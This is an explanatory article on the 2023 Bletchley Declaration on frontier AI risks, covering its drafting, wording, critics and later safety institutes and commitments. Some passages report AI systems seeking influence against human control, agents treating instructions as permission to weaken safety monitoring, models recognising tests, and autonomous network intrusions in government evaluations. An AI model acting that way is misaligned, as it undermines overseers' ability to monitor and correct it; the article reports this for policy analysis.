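# The Bletchley Declaration on Frontier AI Risks (2023)

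## How the Declaration was written and what it says

The Bletchley Declaration is a short international statement on the benefits and risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British government published it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the English estate where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it, as did the European Union. The text is about a thousand words long and is not legally binding.

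Countries endorsed the Declaration, meaning that they publicly agreed to its text. The official version, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the countries represented but has no signatures, although many newspapers wrote that countries "signed" it. The list does not include Russia, but it includes the EU and nine European countries: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine. It also includes the United States, Canada, Brazil and Chile from the Americas, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa. The other countries listed are Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.

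Twenty-eight countries and the EU originally signed the Declaration, but published totals vary. TIME reported 29 nations, which is correct if the EU counts as one. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) lists 29 countries plus the EU, which is one too many. The Independent reported that 27 countries attended, which matches the list of signatories if the UK, as host, is excluded. New Zealand did not attend the summit but joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, so the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

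### Origins of the summit

Before 2023 the British government left existing regulators to deal with AI where people used it, such as in banks or hospitals, and avoided regulating the technology directly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says more people doubted that this approach was enough after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. A House of Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that Britain hold an AI summit in London by the end of 2019, but that proposal focused on the ethical use of AI, and the committee thought many of the hopes and fears about the technology were "out of kilter with reality".

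On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which his government considered the three most advanced AI developers. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" (threats to humanity's survival). Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in which researchers and company heads called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

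Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day of his talks with President Joe Biden in Washington. The summit had both safety and commercial aims from the start. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the risks and refers to the experts' warning of the week before, but much of the rest is about industry. British ministers pointed to the 50,000 people who worked in AI in the UK and to the companies then opening offices in London, and argued that leaving the EU let the country act faster.

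About three months before the summit, the UK government announced that Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black would lead the negotiations. Clifford was a technology investor who chaired ARIA, the state agency for ambitious research, and Black was a former senior diplomat. In early September the government opened formal talks with other countries and published five objectives for the summit. The two that most shaped the Declaration were a shared understanding of the risks and a process for countries to keep working together. The others concerned safety measures inside companies, joint research, and good uses of AI.

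Clifford later described the work in *Matt Clifford*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He spent ten weeks on the summit, part of that time in Beijing, after a decision to invite China that some in Sunak's party disliked. The British team distinguished between cooperation among Western governments, which could go into some depth, and cooperation that included everybody, which would be "thin", as the team had said publicly from the first day. The Declaration belongs to the second kind.

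### From the leaked draft to the final text

By mid-October the British were circulating a draft. Bloomberg saw a version dated 16 October, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted much of it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed many of the same sentences but took them from Bloomberg, so everything publicly known about the draft comes from one leaked copy. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. They had finished by the morning of 1 November, when Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened the summit by announcing that the delegations had already agreed. TIME is therefore wrong to report that the countries reached the Declaration after two days of deliberation.

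The table sets the sentences that Bloomberg quoted beside their final form.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text of 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | AI "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" responsibly | AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" responsibly |
| Weight of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
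| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| What developers should watch | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
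| Yardsticks for testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The change to the line on control matters most. The draft described a fear long familiar among AI safety researchers, that a capable system might gather influence for itself and resist the people in charge of it. The final text refers instead to a mismatch between what a system does and what people wanted. This wording is vaguer but broader. It still covers a system that seeks power, but it also covers an AI agent that misreads an instruction and wipes a company's records, which the draft did not. However, a minister who read only the final text would not learn that some experts expect AI systems to seek power.

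Most of the other changes loosen the text. The negotiators changed "must" to "should" and "clear" metrics to "appropriate" ones. The draft called misuse and control the most significant frontier risks, while the final version calls them "substantial" risks that "may" arise and does not use the word "dangerous" at all. Yet the negotiators kept "catastrophic", which Sunak had been pressing other countries to accept, and replaced "significant" harm with "serious" harm, which is if anything a little stronger. They also expanded the sentence on developers. The draft, as Bloomberg quoted it, only gave developers a responsibility for safety; the final text adds safety testing and evaluations as ways they might meet it.

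No public reporting identifies who asked for which change. Milligan and Deutsch reported only that in mid-October the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety and an approach in line with the EU's own AI legislation, with attention to cyber-attacks and to advanced systems escaping control. That does not show who preferred the milder sentence on control. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the British published in their own name on 2 November, refers to "loss of control" without softening it. The host evidently had no objection to blunt language, which suggests that the milder phrase came out of the negotiations, though not who asked for it.

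### The text in order

The Declaration opens with AI's potential to improve human wellbeing, peace and prosperity. The governments hope it will help with public services, food security, science, clean energy and the climate. The opening also sets out the general principle that AI should be safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Much of this vocabulary was already common in diplomacy. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 that also call for AI that is human-centred, safe and accountable. The Declaration doesn't define "human-centric", "trustworthy" or "responsible". "Responsible" is the oddest of the three, since responsibility ordinarily belongs to the people who build or use a system.

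The Declaration next addresses everyday risks. AI systems already affect decisions about housing, jobs, health and justice, and the governments list many issues that need attention in these areas, including bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight. They mention manipulated and deceptive content separately. They call all of these issues "critically important" and urgent. Critics of the summit still thought it had spent too little time on such harms, and the text gives them some support because the agenda near the end covers only frontier risk.

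The declaration's central paragraph, the fourth, begins by defining frontier AI as two kinds of system. The first is highly capable general-purpose models, including foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The second is narrow systems, built for a single purpose, that could cause comparable harm. For example, a program that can only design biological molecules might qualify if somebody could use it to design a pathogen. To count as frontier AI, either kind must match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models".

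The word "today" makes this definition ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the frontier is a fixed line that many ordinary commercial models have since crossed. If it means the day someone applies the definition, frontier AI is always the leading group of systems at that time. The second reading is the usual one, and it better suits a text that looks ahead to further summits. It is also consistent with Clifford's remark to The Washington Post, in *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023), that the summit was about "next year's models". At the same event Dario Gil, the research director of IBM, objected to the phrase "frontier model" and asked for more scientific language. His objection had some merit, because the definition does not specify a quantity of computing power, a test score or a list of abilities. Two governments could therefore disagree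 about whether a given model falls under it, with nothing in the text to settle the matter.

The governments then name two sources of danger. The first is misuse, in which an AI system makes it easier for someone to do deliberate harm. The second is "unintended issues of control", which involve alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Alignment is difficult because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and the model may pick up a habit that earned approval in training but differs from what they wanted. Loss of control is the graver outcome, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot correct the systems. The governments attribute these dangers partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do,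 which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

The Declaration refers to "human intent" without specifying whose intent counts. A model's developer, the business that builds a product on it, the user, the country's government and the public may all want different things. For example, a chatbot that writes a convincing bank letter for a fraudster follows its user's intent, and the result is misuse. If it refuses, it puts its developer's intent above its user's. Alignment in the Declaration's sense therefore requires some ranking of the people involved, which the text doesn't provide. This omission probably made agreement easier, because governments as different as those of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States could each accept the phrase and interpret it in their own way.

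The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that most worry the governments, and adds that frontier AI may amplify the existing risk of disinformation. Its best-known sentence describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm corresponds to misuse, and unintentional harm to failures of control. The text does not contain the word "existential", which Sunak and the company heads had used in May, or "extinction", which the experts' statement had used.

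In the Declaration, countries resolve to cooperate. They recognise the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and allow each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. They also want civil society and universities involved, and they support policies that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

The Declaration uses its firmest language for companies. It assigns those who develop frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, especially unusually powerful and potentially harmful ones. The governments encourage them and all other "relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. No company was a party to the Declaration, and it commits no government to check whether companies meet this responsibility or to act if they do not.

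The Declaration then sets out a two-part agenda. The first part is to identify the risks that countries share and build a common scientific understanding of them, which must be kept up to date as capabilities grow. The second is for each country to build its own "risk-based policies", along with more transparency from developers, suitable metrics, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside government. To serve both parts, the countries resolve to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but they do not say who will run it, who will pay for it or when it should exist. The British had also circulated a proposal with the October draft for an international report on the state of the science, which went forward as a separate agreement on the second day.

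The Declaration ends with the sentence "We look forward to meeting again in 2024," which contains the only date in the agreed text. The organisers announced more definite plans for a summit in South Korea six months later and another in France six months after that.

### What the governments bound themselves to do

The Declaration's wording commits the governments to very little. They "affirm" five times and "resolve" four times, and they also "welcome", "note" and "encourage". The Declaration never uses "shall", as a treaty normally would. "Resolve" is the closest of its verbs to a promise, but the countries resolve only to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a research network and sustain a dialogue. It would be hard to show that a government had failed to do any of these.

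The Declaration tends to add a qualifier where it comes close to promising action. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times. The clearest example is the resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which makes only the action optional. "Existing fora" or "existing international fora" also occurs five times, each time followed by "other relevant initiatives". This wording favours working through bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD over creating a new institution, though the summits themselves could count as one of the initiatives. The text sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and it requires no tests, inspections or penalties.

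It also lacks the clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and disputes that treaties ordinarily contain. The law firm Bird & Bird told its clients in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* that British law was unlikely to change overnight. British officials used stronger language in the UK government's summary, writing that the Declaration "committed countries" to further collaboration on the science. That wording is fair as a political description but not as a legal one.

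According to the same summary, some participants at Bletchley wanted to go further than the Declaration and eventually put companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Others suggested that in certain circumstances developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should test models early in training. Participants also discussed an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They agreed to return to these proposals at later summits. None of them is in the Declaration, whose wording the delegations had settled before the discussions began. The Washington Post took that timing as a sign that governments had reached the limit of what they could agree on before the summit started.

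Clifford did not dispute that the global agreement was limited. He argued in the ChinaTalk interview that autumn 2023 was an unusually good time for China and Western governments to talk, and that nothing lasting would come of it unless somebody wrote down the agreed language. He called the result "small, but it's important".

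## Whether it named the right risks

People at and around the summit disagreed sharply about limiting the Declaration's agenda to frontier risk. Some thought catastrophic risk deserved separate treatment. Others thought this focus drew attention away from existing harms, or that the catastrophic claims were exaggerated. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called the split "very polite but fundamental" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

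### The case for treating catastrophic risk separately

Sunak wanted people to take extreme risks seriously without panicking, which was a difficult message to convey. Martin quotes a newspaper headline in which the prime minister told the public not to be alarmist while admitting that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war. Scientists who worried about extreme risks were blunter. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the letter. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argued before the summit that people had for the first time deliberately set out to build something cleverer than themselves, and looked likely to succeed.

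Supporters of treating catastrophic risks separately argue that a government that waits for proof may wait too long, because developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do and a catastrophe might be impossible to reverse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench rules that do not work, while delay can leave society exposed. Many countries also already have laws that cover bias in lending or hiring, but in 2023 few regulators had the job of checking whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen.

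According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's roundtables, participants in the session on loss of control agreed that the models of the day posed no existential risk. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control, but thought there was too little evidence to rule it out. They suggested that restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable, but the Declaration includes neither idea.

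*The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023), citing the Financial Times, reports that several Chinese academics at the summit had also signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity" than those in the Declaration or in President Biden's executive order of that week. Meyer warned that this was not China's official position, but it suggests that worry about extinction extended beyond British and American technologists.

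### Present harms and the people left out

On 30 October, two days before the Declaration appeared, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. They included Amnesty International, the TUC (the federation of British trade unions) and its American counterpart, the AFL-CIO. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes the letter at length. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems built by the companies trying to shape the rules. They gave examples of people already being harmed: workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode, and communities under biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing.

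The letter objects to both the subject matter and the choice of participants. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had yet to be included in the discussions. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, pointed out that British public bodies were already using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias.

Some of the groups that attended the summit were also dissatisfied. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* describes a letter that 11 participating organisations issued after the Declaration. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the signatories, argued that effort spent on rules against theoretical future risks would be better spent on laws against current ones. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended, said the main conversations left out the workers who label data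 for AI companies. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected to organising policy around risks at all. She wanted lawmakers to start from people's rights and ask how to protect them.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a milder version of the criticism in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, published as Harris (2023), *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. She described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a father wrongly imprisoned after a biased facial recognition match. She asked whether these harms were not "existential" for the people concerned. The play on the word adds little, because a ruined life and the end of humanity are different in kind. But she accepted that AI-enabled cyber-attacks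 and bioweapons were profound threats, and she was right to ask governments to deal with the "full spectrum" of risk.

The Declaration partly answers these critics, since its paragraph on everyday risks covers human rights, bias and privacy. Meyer thought these "broad strokes" acknowledged the concerns about AI's immediate impact.

The answer is weak in other respects, though. In the wording published by the UK government, the countries welcome "the recognition that" these matters need to be addressed, but they do not commit to addressing them. The paragraph does not mention surveillance, policing, or the market power of large technology companies, and it mentions employment only as one of the areas where AI is already in use. On representation, the governments write that civil society has a role to play, but they give it no specific part in the work that follows.

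The history of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit, suggests that the Declaration's agenda mattered more than its list of risks. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks, citing the Declaration's language on the frontier. They expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to cover the rest. The 2026 edition still covers some present harms, including fake sexual images, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots, but the critics had reason to expect that subjects outside the agenda would get less attention.

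It is harder to establish whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to everyday harm. In the same speech, Harris announced a US institute to test the safety of AI models and a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. The US government could evidently start both in the same week, but a country with only a handful of AI specialists might well have to choose between them.

### Exaggeration and open-source AI

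Wodecki (2023), in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, thought the summit's focus on existential threats was misguided and expected it to lead to over-regulation. They worried most about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A licensing system that a large company could afford might be too expensive for a university or a start-up, and a developer who cannot control what users do with a downloaded copy might be unable to comply.

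LeCun and Ng both signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories accept that open models carry risks, but argue that closed models do too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warn that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power. The statement does not claim that catastrophic risks are imaginary, and its signatories acknowledge that they differ on how developers should release open models. They included Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in facial recognition, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister of France, which endorsed the Declaration.

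Martin also worried about exaggeration. He wrote that governments had once heavily emphasized a "Cyber 9/11" and so neglected the ordinary software flaws behind years of theft and disruption, and he feared they would make the same mistake with AI. He considered himself a "securo-pragmatist", someone who sees AI's dangers as separate, manageable problems.

The usual reply to the open-source objection is that the Declaration's definition of frontier AI covers only a few models, so most university projects and small companies fall outside it. The text also does not mention open source or propose licensing. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, told Politico that there should be "a very high bar" for restricting open source.

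This is a good reply for small developers but a poor one for the cases in dispute, which are Meta and any other company that releases the weights of a leading model. Participants in the roundtable on unpredictable advances noted that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. The benefits that the Mozilla signatories describe are also real. Whether they outweigh the risks of an irreversible release depends on how dangerous the model is, and LeCun and Ng doubt the catastrophic claims.

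### The named risks and the evidence since 2023

In 2023 there was little evidence for most of the risks the Declaration names. The roundtable on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. Researchers have learned much more since then, and the results differ a good deal between risks.

Among the risks the declaration named, cybersecurity has the strongest evidence. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. The institute built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. It set OpenAI's models to break into the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure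 fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Members of the public use a more restricted model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones,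 but solved none in the top "Elite" category.

Even so, the change within a year is striking. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyber-attacks autonomously. In the most automated real case they describe, AI did 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion and people made the critical decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the new results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. No catastrophe has followed, but the governments were clearly right to name this risk.

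The evidence on biotechnology is much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

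This result counts against confident claims that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into virus-makers. The models may still have helped, since only nine people finished and the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial tested novices using models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a 2026 model.

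Other findings point towards greater danger. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Bengio and colleagues also describe a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards, which gives some support to the Declaration's inclusion of narrow systems. Strong test scores and weak laboratory results can both be accurate, since handling cells and equipment takes practice that a chatbot can only partly replace.

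On control, the roundtable participants of 2023 found that AI systems needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal. That description is out of date. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The same month, ABC News reported two further cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These incidents fit the Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" well, but they fall short of full loss of control. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the newer model as better at staying within its authorised scope.

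In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, a reason that weakens as models improve. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Bengio and colleagues likewise found that systems up to late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. They also found that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative.

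Disinformation has not turned out as many people feared in 2023. AI can persuade people. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,242 people in which conversations with AI shifted beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. But they found little sign of a comparable effect outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence operations found little evidence that people had shared the material widely. One reason may be that getting a message in front of people is harder than writing it. Bengio and colleagues also found well-documented harm from AI-generated scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, which are closer to Harris's example of the threatened woman than to the Declaration's sentence about disinformation.

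### What would settle the dispute

Better evidence could resolve much of this disagreement. Researchers could repeat the biology trial with current models, more participants and some trained scientists. The AI Security Institute could run its network test with safeguards on and active defenders. Researchers also need to measure the harms that the open letter describes. Bengio and colleagues note that even for fake content, most evidence comes from incident databases, and there are no reliable figures for how common or severe the harm is. To test the claim that catastrophic risk crowds out other subjects, researchers would have to compare the money, staff and legislative time that governments gave to each before and after Bletchley.

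Tests of current models cannot settle the argument over extinction, because it concerns systems that nobody has built. Experts disagree about what those systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. LeCun's side should become less confident if AI systems steadily improve at long, unsupervised tasks, and Russell's side should be reassured if attempts to correct misbehaving agents repeatedly succeed.

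Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI carried a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that killed ten million people. That averages 10,000 deaths a year, so someone who ranks dangers by expected deaths would give it high priority. Mitchell could accept the figure and still hold that a government's first duty is to the man its own faulty software has put in prison. The unions and campaigners who signed the open letter wanted a say in which risks came first, and they would have had the same claim to one even if Sunak's list had been exactly right.

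## Whether non-binding promises led to action

The Declaration created no legal duties, so its practical value depends on what governments and companies did afterwards. Defenders considered it a first step that made later ones possible, while critics considered it ineffective. Some critics thought it let governments look active while companies carried on as before.

### First step or empty gesture

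Ciaran Martin argued in his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government that the alternative to the summit was no discussion at all, because no other country was offering to host a better one. Nobody held such a discussion when engineers were building the internet, he wrote, and people still suffer cyber-attacks as a result. He also thought that rules could not truly be called global without China. On this view, a first text that Beijing and Washington could both accept had to be general. Its value lay in the summits that would follow in South Korea and France, because officials now had to prepare for them and bureaucracies respond to deadlines.

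Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, pointed to specific results in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*: an agreement on testing, a British safety institute, an international advisory panel, a scientific report and a series of further summits. He wrote that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He conceded that its focus was narrow and that governments were still trying to catch up.

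*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, dismisses the Declaration as a jumble of "commonplace platitudes". China and the West had already agreed on principles in 2021, when all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* that the Declaration would have no real impact on regulation. She saw more substance in the EU's draft AI Act, President Biden's executive order and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies.

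Peter Kyle, then the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on companies. Ritchie and colleagues recount that he mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who warned of dangers to "our way of life" and then refused to rush. His objection is strong because relying on goodwill makes less sense as the risk grows. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a public pledge can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

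### Testing by governments

On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies met without China to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, and that governments had a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place. Until then, developers had mostly tested their own models.

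The statement gives developers a responsibility to devise tests but does not oblige them to hand a model to anyone. In it, governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances". Gill nevertheless described the statement as an agreement for developers to submit their models to testing, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes it in similar terms.

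Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. The Lowy Institute had said the institute should be judged on whether it could start work quickly and win genuine cooperation from companies. Cooperation was patchy at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given the institute access to their most advanced models before release, and Nick Clegg of Meta said companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures. Access later improved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a government body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that the institute began large-scale tests as soon as his company provided a model. By December 2026 it was testing OpenAI's newest models against simulated company networks. The institute has met both of the Lowy Institute's criteria, though companies still cooperate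 voluntarily.

The American institute has had a less settled history. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 inside the government's standards agency and gave it $10 million in March 2024, compared with £100 million for the British institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to promote American innovation as well as evaluate models. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and observers took this to mean that it would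 not work on bias or free speech.

At Bletchley, Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist who chaired one of the roundtables, asked for a network of AI safety institutes. ITPro thought it a bad sign that he was still lobbying for cooperation after governments had published the Declaration. Six months later, in Seoul, governments agreed to form one. The ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing statement became its founding members, so China was again absent. In July 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks. That December it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

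### A shared account of the science

Also on 2 November, governments backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, with British civil servants as its secretariat. An international panel would advise on it. Gill compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

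Of the promises made at Bletchley, governments have most fully kept the one to review the evidence on AI risks. It was also the easiest to keep, because a review does not require a company to delay a product or a government to pass a law. Bengio told Computer Weekly in 2024 that companies' promises would eventually need formal regulation behind them.

### What developers promised in Seoul

The Declaration made developers responsible for safety but gave few specifics. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) supplied the detail. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding promise, "not to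 develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The law firm Freshfields noted that companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Six had published nothing: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, along with Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two of these, Mistral and Inflection, had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. Of the other two companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish one.

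Some of the published frameworks omit things the companies promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On a strict reading, only these six of the 20 companies had published what they agreed to, though a company could define its thresholds in some other way.

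*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practices already in use at its rivals would score 54%. When discussing major steps such as pausing development, most of the frameworks also use phrases like "as appropriate", a qualifier that the Declaration uses repeatedly.

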